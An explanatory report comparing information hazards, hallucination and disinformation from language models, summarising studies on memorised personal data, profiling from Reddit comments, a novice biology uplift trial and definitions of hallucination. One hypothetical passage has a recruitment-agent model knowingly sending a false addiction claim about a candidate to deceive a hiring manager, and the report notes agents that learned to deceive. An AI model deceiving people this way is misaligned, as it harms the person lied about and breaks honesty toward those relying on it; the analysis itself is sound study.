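# Information hazards, hallucination and disinformation as separate kinds of harm from language models

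## The three categories and the questions that separate them

Information hazards, hallucination and disinformation are three ways a language model's output can do harm. An information hazard, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, is a risk of harm from spreading true information, as when a model prints a stranger's correct home address. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact without anyone intending the falsehood. Disinformation is misleading content that someone spreads in order to mislead, though philosophers dispute whether it requires that intention. Much of the trouble in applying these categories arises because they aren't quite values of a single variable, even though lists of AI risks often present them that way.

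### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, so that its probabilities match what people tend to write. They then train it further to steer it towards answers that people find useful.

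Text that a language model rates as likely can still be false. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 report by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind, gives an example. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", both true, may assign a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat". The new sentence has the same form as the other two, but it may well be false. Web text also contains novels, jokes, outdated facts and lies, which make the problem worse, but the example shows that training only on true text would not solve it.

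Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model learns spelling and grammar because they follow recurring patterns, but a private person's birthday follows none, so a model fitted to text will tend to produce wrong birthdays even if every sentence in its training data was correct. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors to fitting the distribution of language rather than to producing one word at a time, since human speakers do that too.

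A model can lie only if something in it marks the sentence as false. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) argued in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* that models do not learn patterns from which anyone could reliably determine whether a statement is true. But Kalai and colleagues cite work from the same year in which a model's internal activations predicted whether its answers were right, so it would be too strong to conclude that a model carries no trace of the difference between true and false.

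### Where the division comes from

The threefold division for language models goes back to the two DeepMind papers, which sort 21 risks into six areas. Weidinger and colleagues use "information hazards" for harm from a model that leaks or correctly infers true, sensitive information, such as a trade secret or a diagnosis. "Misinformation harms" come from false, misleading or poor-quality output where the user has no malicious intent. Disinformation, which is deliberate falsehood, falls under "malicious uses", the area for people who use a model to cause harm, along with fraud, malware and surveillance. The researchers completed the first report in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and described the taxonomy as a snapshot that would need updating.

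Some examples fit their categories awkwardly from the start. In an invented dialogue in the 2021 report, a user who means to bribe or blackmail a politician asks about the politician's private life, and the model answers with true secrets. Weidinger and colleagues classified this as an information hazard, though the user's purpose would fit malicious uses just as well. As evidence of misinformation harms, the 2022 paper cites a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide. The chatbot said yes, which is appalling advice but hardly a false statement.

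Weidinger and colleagues put the risk of a chatbot deceiving its user to serve its own objective under "human-computer interaction harms", rather than under misinformation or malicious uses. They anticipated this risk but had not yet seen it in language models. Their main precedent was an experiment in which two software agents, negotiating with each other in ordinary language, learned to deceive although nobody had designed them to.

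In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, collected risks from existing frameworks into a database, which by 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort these into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this list extends the DeepMind taxonomy of 2022. The old division is still easy to see in it. Leaks and correct inferences fall under privacy and security, inadvertent falsehood under misinformation, and disinformation campaigns under malicious actors. Deception by a model has moved to a domain on the safety of AI systems, as one way a system might pursue goals that conflict with human ones.

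The more useful addition is a second classification, in which Slattery and colleagues record whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. This separates intent from topic. Of the risks they coded, 35 per cent were intentional and 35 per cent unintentional, while the sources left the rest unclear. They allow a risk to belong to several domains, and they have not yet formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way.

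A second precursor comes from the study of media. In 2017 *Information Disorder*, a report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan for the Council of Europe, proposed terms to replace "fake news", which politicians were using to attack journalists. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, summarising a later guide by Wardle, defines disinformation as intentionally false content designed to cause harm, misinformation as false content that people share without realising it is false or misleading, and malinformation as genuine information that people share to cause harm. These terms classify content by whether it is true and whether it is meant to harm, and they leave true content shared without intent to harm unnamed.

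| | No intent to harm | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **False content** | Misinformation | Disinformation |
| **True content** | (no term) | Malinformation |

This scheme resembles DeepMind's, but Wardle and Derakhshan ask whether someone means to *harm*, whereas Weidinger and colleagues define disinformation by an intention to *mislead*. Someone who lies to protect a friend misleads without meaning harm, and a blackmailer who publishes genuine photographs harms without misleading anyone. The protective lie also reveals a mismatch between the table and the definitions. It belongs in the table's cell for misinformation because it is false and not meant to harm, but Wardle's definition of misinformation covers only people who do not realise that what they share is false or misleading. Many writers use the word more broadly, for false or misleading content whatever the intention behind it,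 and this report does the same unless otherwise noted.

The empty cell, true content shared without intent to harm, matters more for language models than it did for newspapers. Students of media hardly need a name for such content, because to them it is ordinary communication. But when a model prints a real patient's diagnosis in reply to an innocent question, that output belongs in the same cell. It is a central case of an information hazard, which, unlike malinformation, does not require malice.

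The columns depend on the intent of whoever is spreading the content, so the same text can also move to a different cell when someone else spreads it. A fabricated rumour starts as disinformation and becomes misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on.

### Three questions

Both schemes run together questions that are easier to handle one at a time:

- Is the content true?
- Did anyone aim to mislead?
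- How does the harm come about?

Whether a sentence is true depends on how it relates to the world, so in principle one can check it without looking at the model or the user. The question about aim concerns the intentions behind the sentence, which may be those of a user, a developer, someone who planted text where a model would pick it up, or possibly the model itself. Slattery and colleagues allow for that last case, since they count a risk as intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether by a person or an AI system. The question about harm is who comes to believe what, and what happens next. A wrong dosage can hurt the reader who follows it, while a correct address can hurt someone else, who may never learn that the exchange took place.

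Each label covers a different set of these questions. An information hazard is true content that could do harm, whatever the aim behind it. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that nobody intended to be false, and it may do no harm (the three wrong birthdays presumably hurt no one). Disinformation is defined mostly by its aim. Its content must also be misleading, but it can be literally true.

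An event can fit two labels, or fit none of them well. Sidhu and colleagues, who study how people record AI failures in incident databases, observe that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They think having several taxonomies can be an advantage, because each describes a different aspect of an incident. That seems right as long as the people using a label remember which question it answers.

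### One sentence, several cases

In an invented example, a nurse named Anna Berg has applied for a job, and a language model has just shown the hiring manager the sentence "Anna Berg was treated for alcohol addiction in 2019."

Suppose first that it is true. Years ago a relative mentioned the treatment in a public post, the post ended up in the training data, and the model has reproduced it. Weidinger and colleagues report a similar leak, in which GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, gave out phone numbers and email addresses from its training text without any malicious prompting. Nobody aimed to mislead the manager, whose new belief is correct. This is an information hazard because the harm comes from the manager learning something that was Anna's to tell or keep private. It would still be one if the model had inferred the treatment from other things Anna had written, but the remedy would change,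 because deleting the relative's post stops a leak and does much less to prevent an inference.

Now suppose that Anna never had any treatment. The manager asked for a summary of her background, and because the training data contained almost nothing about her, the model filled the gap with a sentence of a familiar form. That sentence is a hallucination, like the one about Leila's cat, but this one could harm Anna's career. According to the analysis by Kalai and colleagues, a model is likely to get one-off personal facts such as a past illness wrong. The manager may react just as before, but Anna can now honestly deny the sentence and ask for a correction, which she couldn't do when it was true.

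A third possibility is that a rival for the job, who knows the story is false, asked the model to write a dozen posts in the voices of former colleagues, and the manager found them. The rival wants both to mislead and to harm, so this is disinformation under either definition. The model may have done nothing unusual, since a novelist with a character called Anna Berg could send much the same request. Weidinger and colleagues warn that telling the two requests apart may require knowing the user's intention, which a developer may be unable to learn, or may learn only by compromising the user's privacy.

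The model itself may also aim to deceive. For example, it might work as an agent for a recruitment firm, with instructions to get a different candidate hired. It has Anna's file, which records no such treatment, and its internal states represent the sentence as false. Although no human asked it to deceive anyone, it sends the sentence to the manager because a manager who believes it will choose the other candidate. This is a lie, meaning an assertion that the speaker represents as false and makes in order to be believed. Whether it is also disinformation depends on whether a model can have the relevant kind of intention. The text could be identical to the hallucinated version, so only evidence about the model's workings, or about its behaviour in other situations, could distinguish the two.

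Small changes to the story produce cases that are hard to classify. If the model makes the sentence up, as in the hallucination, but it happens to be true, it is still a hallucination in the sense used here because the claim had no support, yet it reveals Anna's secret. If the rival spreads the true sentence out of spite, Wardle and Derakhshan would call it malinformation, it is an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, and it could equally count as a malicious use in the DeepMind taxonomy. Weidinger and colleagues introduce information hazards as a category for true information, but in discussing it they note that a false inference about someone can lead to discrimination if people believe it.

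A misleading truth is the hardest variant for the scheme to classify. Suppose Anna did have the treatment, and a model summarising her career mentions it but leaves out the years of steady, sober work that followed. The manager concludes that she drinks. Every statement in the summary is accurate and supported, so there is no hallucination. If nobody intended the omission, there is no disinformation on the usual definition either. One could call it an information hazard, but that label doesn't indicate that the harm comes from the manager's false belief.

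Wardle found a similar difficulty with people who share information. In *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, a 2023 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Wardle called the 2017 terms "an overly simple, tidy framework I no longer find useful". The essay's main example is "Lynda", a fictional composite of people Wardle follows online, who carefully reads vaccine inserts and regulatory hearings and posts accurate snippets from them to support a false story. Lynda checks sources and sincerely wants to warn people, so on Wardle's account she is neither a misinformer nor a disinformation agent. Wardle objects to judging posts one at a time when the narrative they build is what persuades people. A summary of Anna's life made only of accurate sentences would also pass a check that judged each sentence separately.

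## Information hazards, or harm from true content

Fact-checking does not help against information hazards, because the content does harm by being correct. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk that comes from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that "may cause harm ...". The definition covers both direct harm, such as when an employer reads a patient's diagnosis, and harm that occurs only once someone uses the information, such as by building a weapon from a blueprint.

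The definition concerns risk, so information can be a hazard even if it has caused no harm. Convergence Analysis, an existential risk research group, explains in a guide to the term that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The guide recommends using the label only when there is some specific reason to expect harm, since otherwise it could apply to all biological research.

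### Three limits of the definition

The brackets around "true" are probably there because people disagree about whether information is true by definition. The word is redundant for those who think it is, but readers who accept the phrase "false information" need it to know that the definition covers only true information. The brackets let both groups read the definition the same way. Bostrom assumes that there are truths and that people sometimes know them, without arguing about what truth is.

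He also leaves out harm from false information. He acknowledges that such harm exists, and gives the example of people who come to believe that a carcinogenic drug is safe, or that a safe drug is carcinogenic. He excludes it at least partly because he thinks many of the ways falsehoods do harm are obvious, and he wants to catalogue risks that people overlook.

In a footnote, Bostrom sets aside utterances that do harm as commands. A dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!" can cause great harm, but the harm comes from soldiers obeying, not from anyone learning a fact. The same would apply to a language model agent that orders another program to delete a hospital's records. A recipe is also written in imperatives, but it conveys information. "Bake for an hour" implies that an hour's baking will produce the cake, which can be true or false.

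### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorts information hazards by how the information is transmitted. A data hazard comes from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, and once somebody has shown that a bomb is possible, others know that an effort to build one can succeed.

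An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already known. A person who wants to do harm has many possible methods and must search for a good one. If a country's experts talk mainly about defending against viral attacks, they signal that viruses are a promising weapon. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

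This category matters for language models because much of what they produce is already in print. A model may contribute by picking out the few pages in an enormous literature that serve the user's purpose, which is the search Bostrom had in mind.

He also classifies hazards by their effects, which range from losing a war to learning the end of a film. A job applicant who gets the job because she knows more harms her rival through true information without intending to, so the concept is wider than malinformation. Convergence Analysis warns that people often misuse the term to mean only information that harms the person who learns it, as a spoiler does. The most worrying cases harm other people. Another group of effects, "risks of irrationality and error", includes what Bostrom calls biasing hazards, so the accurate but misleading summary of Anna's career probably fits his scheme after all.

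### How the term narrowed

Writers on language models use the term more narrowly. Weidinger and colleagues apply it to private or sensitive information, and most of their examples are secrets that belong to someone. They report, for example, that Copilot, a coding tool that uses GPT-3, leaked working API keys (passwords that give one program access to another).

A pathogen's genetic sequence doesn't belong to anyone in the way a patient's diagnosis does. It fits Bostrom's definition, but the DeepMind taxonomy has no obvious place for it under information hazards, and puts help with malware under malicious uses. This makes some sense, because a leaked diagnosis can do harm even if the user makes no mistake and means no harm, while technical instructions do little until a user acts on them. But using "information hazards" this narrowly makes it easy to forget that both harms come from true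 content, and that a more accurate model would make both worse.

Researchers can check whether a model leaks personal data by comparing its output with the text it learned from. But they have to watch people try to do something difficult with the model's help to find out whether it makes them more dangerous.

### Personal data, repeated and inferred

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, looked for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) that models repeat from their training text. They chose Pythia, a family of open models, because its training text, the Pile, is public and searchable. They wrote software to find such items in the Pile, then checked samples of its output by hand and confirmed 483 as genuine.

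For each item, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded it in the original document, then had it continue with the most likely token at each step. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, compared with 2.7 per cent for the smallest, which had 160 million. The largest model reproduced email addresses most often, at nearly 20 per cent, and phone numbers least often, at under 5 per cent. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, so even a small percentage could affect many people.

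But a model that completes an address correctly may have memorised it or pieced it together from the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 32 languages with another group of open models. The researchers measured how much of each address or number the prompt revealed, for instance by containing the owner's name or a fax number that differed by one digit. Their largest model completed about 1 per cent of the email addresses when given the preceding text. Nearly all the successes came from prompts that overlapped heavily with the answer, and the success rate fell close to zero when the researchers excluded prompts that revealed at least half of the address.

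They also tried prompts that gave only some details about a person, such as a name. The models then very rarely produced correct email addresses, and about 80 per cent of the correct ones were Gmail addresses, typically in a common format such as first name, full stop, last name. The models could produce such addresses even when the training data did not contain them.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated how much personal data models memorise. Subramani and colleagues did not control for hints in the prompt, so some of their 13.6 per cent may also be guesses. But names can't explain all of the results, because the largest Pythia model also reproduced 14 per cent of the IP addresses, which can't be derived from a name. A similar address earlier in the document might still have helped. Both teams used older open models because they needed to know what was in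 the training data, which most developers of modern models don't publish. Their percentages may not apply to current commercial systems.

Inference may well be the larger problem. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues listed it as a risk that they expected but had not yet observed in language models. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested it on 93,591 comments from 208 real Reddit users, after removing comments in which people directly stated their age or sex. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turned each user's comments into a network of linked facts and then answered questions from the network. It got the user's age right in 80.8 per cent of cases and sex in 88.5 per cent, or 84.6 per cent overall. A simpler method, in which the model read a user's whole history at once, did better at 92.1 per cent, but it failed on seven users whose histories were too long.

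The scoring was fairly lenient. A close guess at someone's age counted as correct, as did a range that contained it. Random guessing would also get a person's sex right about half the time. In a second test, on invented users, the system scored 86.7 per cent across eight traits, including income, occupation and place of birth.

Such inference is hard to prevent because each comment may reveal little on its own. For one invented user, the system inferred a low income from remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life. Users can remain fairly easy to profile even after deleting their most revealing comments. Khan and colleagues took 30 Reddit users whose traits the system had inferred correctly and deleted the comments it had relied on, typically about 3 per cent of a user's history. The system still inferred 73.3 per cent of those traits correctly, compared with 88.3 per cent when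 they deleted the same number of comments at random.

### Whether a model makes novices more capable

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that causes no known disease. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no biology teaching. The models ran without their developers' safety filters, so the trial comes closer to measuring the help they could give than the help a company would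 allow.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that access to models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

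The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people who did not, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because beginners in a laboratory need to see how to perform the physical steps.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They caution against treating the result as a worst case, and they tested models from the summer of 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests can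 overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab, but much weaker evidence about what a beginner could do today.

### Four hard cases for the truth condition

The Reddit profiler was wrong about 15 per cent of the time, and readers would have had trouble spotting the mistakes. A mistaken inference can still do damage if people believe it, and Weidinger and colleagues give the example of one about a person's sexual orientation. By Bostrom's definition, such an inference is not an information hazard and belongs with misinformation. The person it describes can deny it, but may have to reveal something private to prove it wrong.

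False inferences can also persist. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, had 12 models keep notes on two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. They saw no model withdraw an inference because the user later contradicted it. GPT-5.5 noted that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle", and kept the note after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The test somewhat favored this result, since the models were instructed to retain earlier notes.

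The truth condition clearly classifies each of these inferences once somebody has checked whether it is true. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether to let a model profile its customers, because the same process will produce correct and mistaken inferences, and the company has to weigh both.

Technical instructions are harder to classify because they are often partly wrong. In the laboratory trial, the same models gave participants wrong DNA sequences but usable steps for growing cells. A procedure succeeds or fails as a whole, so it isn't enough to apply the definition claim by claim and count only the correct steps as hazardous. One wrong ingredient can make nine correct steps useless to a beginner, while an expert can correct the mistake and use the rest. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. The hazard therefore depends on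 the reader as well as the text. A mistake can also create a separate danger, such as an accident, which is harm from false content. Even instructions with every detail wrong might convey a true general idea, which would make them an idea hazard.

A language model's guess can be true even if nothing supports it. Bostrom doesn't require information to have a source, so a harmful correct guess is an information hazard. That seems right for an email address that a model has guessed from a name, because a threatening message will arrive whether or not the model had evidence for the address. In some of the tests in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), most of the email addresses that the models got right were not recalled verbatim from the training data. Deleting an address from the training data won't help much if the model can still work it out.

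It is less obvious whether a correct guess about an illness counts as an information hazard. If a model guesses that Anna had treatment for addiction and happens to be right, the hiring manager has a true belief but hardly knowledge, and the subtitle of Bostrom's paper refers to "potential harms from knowledge". But Anna cannot honestly deny the claim, and that matters more to her than how the model arrived at it.

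People who measure unsupported claims count a guess as unsupported even if it happens to be right. In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Another model then judged 143,616 claims about the users. In a sample, it agreed with a human checker 95 per cent of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether a claim was unsupported. On average, 41.6 per cent of a model's claims were unsupported. The rate rose from 27 per cent for gifts to 58 per cent for homes, where the three facts were of very little help. A claim counted as unsupported even if it matched the user's full profile, which the tested models had not seen. By that standard, the lucky guess about Anna is a hallucination as well as an information hazard.

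Information that is already public can still cause harm. The addresses that Pythia repeated came from a public collection, the Reddit profiler worked from comments that users had posted online, and attention hazards by definition involve things that are already known. But some facts are so widely available that they may no longer count as private. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* gives the example of a celebrity's birthday, which appears on many websites.

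The harm depends on how much the output adds to what people would have found without it. Giving the celebrity's birthday adds almost nothing, but giving an income that someone could infer only by reading hundreds of comments adds a good deal, since hardly anyone would read them all. Hong and colleagues made this comparison in their trial by letting the control group use the internet, so any advantage of the model group had to come from more than access to published facts.

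### Whether the truth condition is too narrow

The mistaken inference and the faulty instructions both give some reason to think that Bostrom was wrong to limit information hazards to true information. Someone who loses a job over a rumour is harmed just as much if the rumour is false. A developer assessing a model before release can't know which of its future statements will be true. And if Bostrom excluded falsehoods mainly to focus one paper on neglected risks, researchers who study language models needn't do the same, because these models produce true and false statements by the same process, often in the same paragraph.

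But dropping the condition that the content be true would erase the contrast with misinformation. If an information hazard is any content that might do harm, then a wrong dosage and an invented criminal record are both information hazards. The contrast is worth keeping because greater accuracy fixes a wrong dosage but makes a leaked home address more useful to a stalker. Similarly, if the models in the laboratory trial had given correct DNA sequences, they would presumably have helped the novices more. A developer can first try to correct a falsehood, but has to withhold true content to prevent harm from it, for example by training the model to refuse or by removing the knowledge from it.

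This seems a good enough reason to keep the condition, as long as nobody treats the label as a measure of how bad the harm is. A false inference may well hurt someone more than a true one. Anyone who wants to count all the people profiling harms needs a wider term, and can then ask separately how many of the inferences were correct.

### El Mawas's rival definition

The philosopher Omar El Mawas uses the same term for something quite different in *Information Hazards as Activity and Content*, a 2025 article in the journal Episteme. He defines an information hazard as anything that, by means of content, "can undermine the achievement of the epistemic aim of information". That aim is, at a minimum, to seek and accept truth or to avoid and reject falsehood. Drugging people would also stop them from getting at the truth, but it doesn't count because it doesn't work through content. Warmongering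 speech that puts people in a state where they judge badly may count.

El Mawas writes that he "coined" the term, but Bostrom's paper appeared fourteen years earlier. El Mawas doesn't cite that paper, so he gives no argument against its definition. He sets out to explain what misinformation and disinformation are, and does so by separating content from the activity of spreading it.

Falsehoods are his clearest cases. A false statement can lead people away from the truth whatever the audience or setting, while a true statement does so only if it is likely to leave a false impression. He takes an example from the philosopher Mona Simion, in which a trusted journalist reports even the slightest scientific disagreement about climate change or vaccines. Each report is accurate, but together they make settled questions look open.

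The two definitions differ so much because Bostrom is concerned with dangers *from* information and El Mawas with dangers *to* it. Harm, which is essential to the first definition, is absent from the second. The true sentence about Anna's treatment gives the manager an accurate belief, so it is no hazard in the newer sense, and neither is a correct blueprint for a bomb. A chatbot's wrong answer about a stranger's birthday is a hazard in that sense even if it hurts nobody. Applying both definitions to the cases above gives these results:

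| Content | Bostrom | El Mawas |
|---|---|---|
| False inference about a person that others believe | No, because it is false | Yes, a clear case |
| Technical instructions that are partly wrong | Yes, for correct parts that could enable harm | Yes, for the wrong parts |
| Correct guess with no source | Yes, if it could do harm | Only if it misleads, for instance about the evidence behind it |
| Fact already public | Yes, if repeating it adds to the risk of harm | Only if it misleads |
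| Accurate but misleading summary | Yes, if it could do harm | Yes |

Both definitions cover the misleading summary, and El Mawas better explains what went wrong there, which is that the manager came away with a false belief. But his definition doesn't cover leaked addresses or dangerous technical knowledge, because people who learn such things learn something true. It would also make any hallucination that someone might believe an information hazard, and leave harm from true content without a name.

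## Hallucination, or false content that nobody intended

Researchers first used "hallucination" to describe machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. As Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2026), researchers then applied the word to summaries, where it meant anything the source document did not support. They later applied it to chatbots, which often answer without a source document, and there it usually means a fluent but false statement about the world.

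Both standards remain in use, and a text can meet one but fail the other. If a newspaper article gives the wrong year for a merger, a summary that repeats the mistake is faithful to the article but false, while one that corrects it is true but unfaithful. People who work on summaries also distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which can't be verified from the source but may be true. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can get better at staying faithful to documents while getting worse at stating facts. A claim that some technique reduces hallucinations by 40 per cent therefore means little unless we know which standard the test used.

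### Inaccurate world modelling

Liu and colleagues try to cover all these uses with a single definition, on which a hallucination is inaccurate modelling of the world that shows in the output. To apply it, an evaluator has to specify three things:

- the reference world, meaning whatever counts as the truth for this task, such as a document, a database or the position on a chessboard
- the part of that world the model can see
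- a rule for settling conflicts, such as "the document overrides general knowledge"

The evaluator then breaks the output into separate claims and marks each as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

The definition also covers agents, which take actions as well as produce text. In one example, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that says it will click "Submit" has hallucinated a button. If it described the form correctly but then clicked "Cancel", its error would be a bad choice rather than a hallucination.

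The definition handles extrinsic hallucinations poorly. It counts only false claims, and it classes a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts as unknown. An evaluator can avoid this problem by treating the document as complete, so that anything missing from it is false, but that is a strong assumption for a newspaper article.

Liu and colleagues want to exclude cases where a model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned from training to sound confident anyway, which they regard as a problem of incentives. Their formal definition can't exclude these cases because it depends only on what the model wrote, so it would count both confident bluffs and deliberate lies as hallucinations.

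### Confident incorrectness

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "hallucination" only for wrong answers that the model gives without expressing doubt. A test may mark "I don't know" as a failure, but that answer warns the reader. The researchers consider a confident error more dangerous because it gives no warning.

One study examined 91 papers on text models, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error, and only 23 per cent treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. The study also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

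Kim and colleagues propose a re-elicitation test to divide hallucinations further. An evaluator takes a question the model got wrong and asks it again in about ten other wordings that add no hints, while also varying the instructions and the settings that control randomness. If any attempt produces the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. Psychologists use that term for errors such as answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, despite knowing that it was Noah. If every attempt produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a *confabulation*, and the model probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. If no attempt succeeds but the model expresses doubt at least once, the case is classified as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination.

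They tested this on trivia questions with two fairly small open models. Of the models' wrong answers, 62 per cent were semantic illusions and 36 per cent were confabulations. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 per cent. The division also helped predict which errors could be fixed. Methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only about 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20 per cent of the confabulations.

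One weakness of the test is that it counts a single right answer as evidence that the model can retrieve the fact, though the answer might be a lucky guess. On a yes-or-no question, a model that knew nothing would almost certainly pass within ten attempts. Trivia questions are harder to guess because they have more possible answers, but the models typically answered only 13 to 17 per cent of the rewordings correctly when the error was a semantic illusion.

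The labels also don't always match the definition. Suppose a user asks a question and gets a confident wrong answer, and an evaluator later gets the model to say "I don't know" by using a different instruction. The case is then labeled expressed uncertainty, even though the user received what Kim and colleagues call a hallucination. The labels describe how a model handles a question across many attempts, but anyone assessing harm needs to know which answer the user read.

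### Sherlock Holmes's address

Liu and colleagues open with an example that shows how the definitions differ. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and the question "Where does Sherlock Holmes live?" It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address.

Someone who studies summaries would call this reply a hallucination because it conflicts with the supplied text, while someone who tests general knowledge would not, because it is true. Under the unified definition, whether it counts depends on which source the evaluator's rule puts first when the text and the real world conflict. In a reading exercise, the passage should take priority, so the reply is a hallucination. If the user wants to post Holmes a letter, the real world should take priority, so the reply is correct and useful.

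Defining hallucination as confident incorrectness leaves the same choice open. The model expressed no doubt, so its reply is a hallucination if the only correct answer is "221B Baker Street", but not if "no real address" also counts as correct. Under the stricter answer key, the reply would probably be a semantic illusion, since the model would surely give the address under some other wording of the question.

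The last two definitions conflict less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues explain where an answer key comes from, while Kim and colleagues take the key as given and ask how confidently the model departed from it. Neither definition mentions intention, so anyone who wants hallucination to exclude lies has to add that nobody intended the falsehood.

### Why prediction produces errors on rare facts

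Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical account of why errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They compare writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile if one accepts every statement whose probability, according to the model, exceeds a certain cutoff. They prove that, roughly,

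error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The full version subtracts two terms that are usually small. If someone never appears in the training text, the model can only guess whether a statement of their birthday is true, so it sorts about half of such statements wrongly. Doubling that gives an error rate close to 100 per cent, as expected when 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

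One of the two small terms measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly, because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. Ordinary training rewards good prediction, so it pushes the model away from this safe but useless strategy.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that models which predict text well should produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions. They gave a simpler bound for facts that follow no pattern. After this first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, the model should hallucinate on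 at least 20 per cent of birthday facts overall. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data matters because it indicates how many never appear. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, there are probably many species she hasn't seen, and about a fifth of her future sightings will be of new ones. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in a model's training data, users will ask it about many people whose birthdays don't appear there.

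This fits the observation that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) mentions a test in which ChatGPT made up only 0.6 per cent of its academic references on topics with a broad scientific consensus. People presumably write a lot about such topics.

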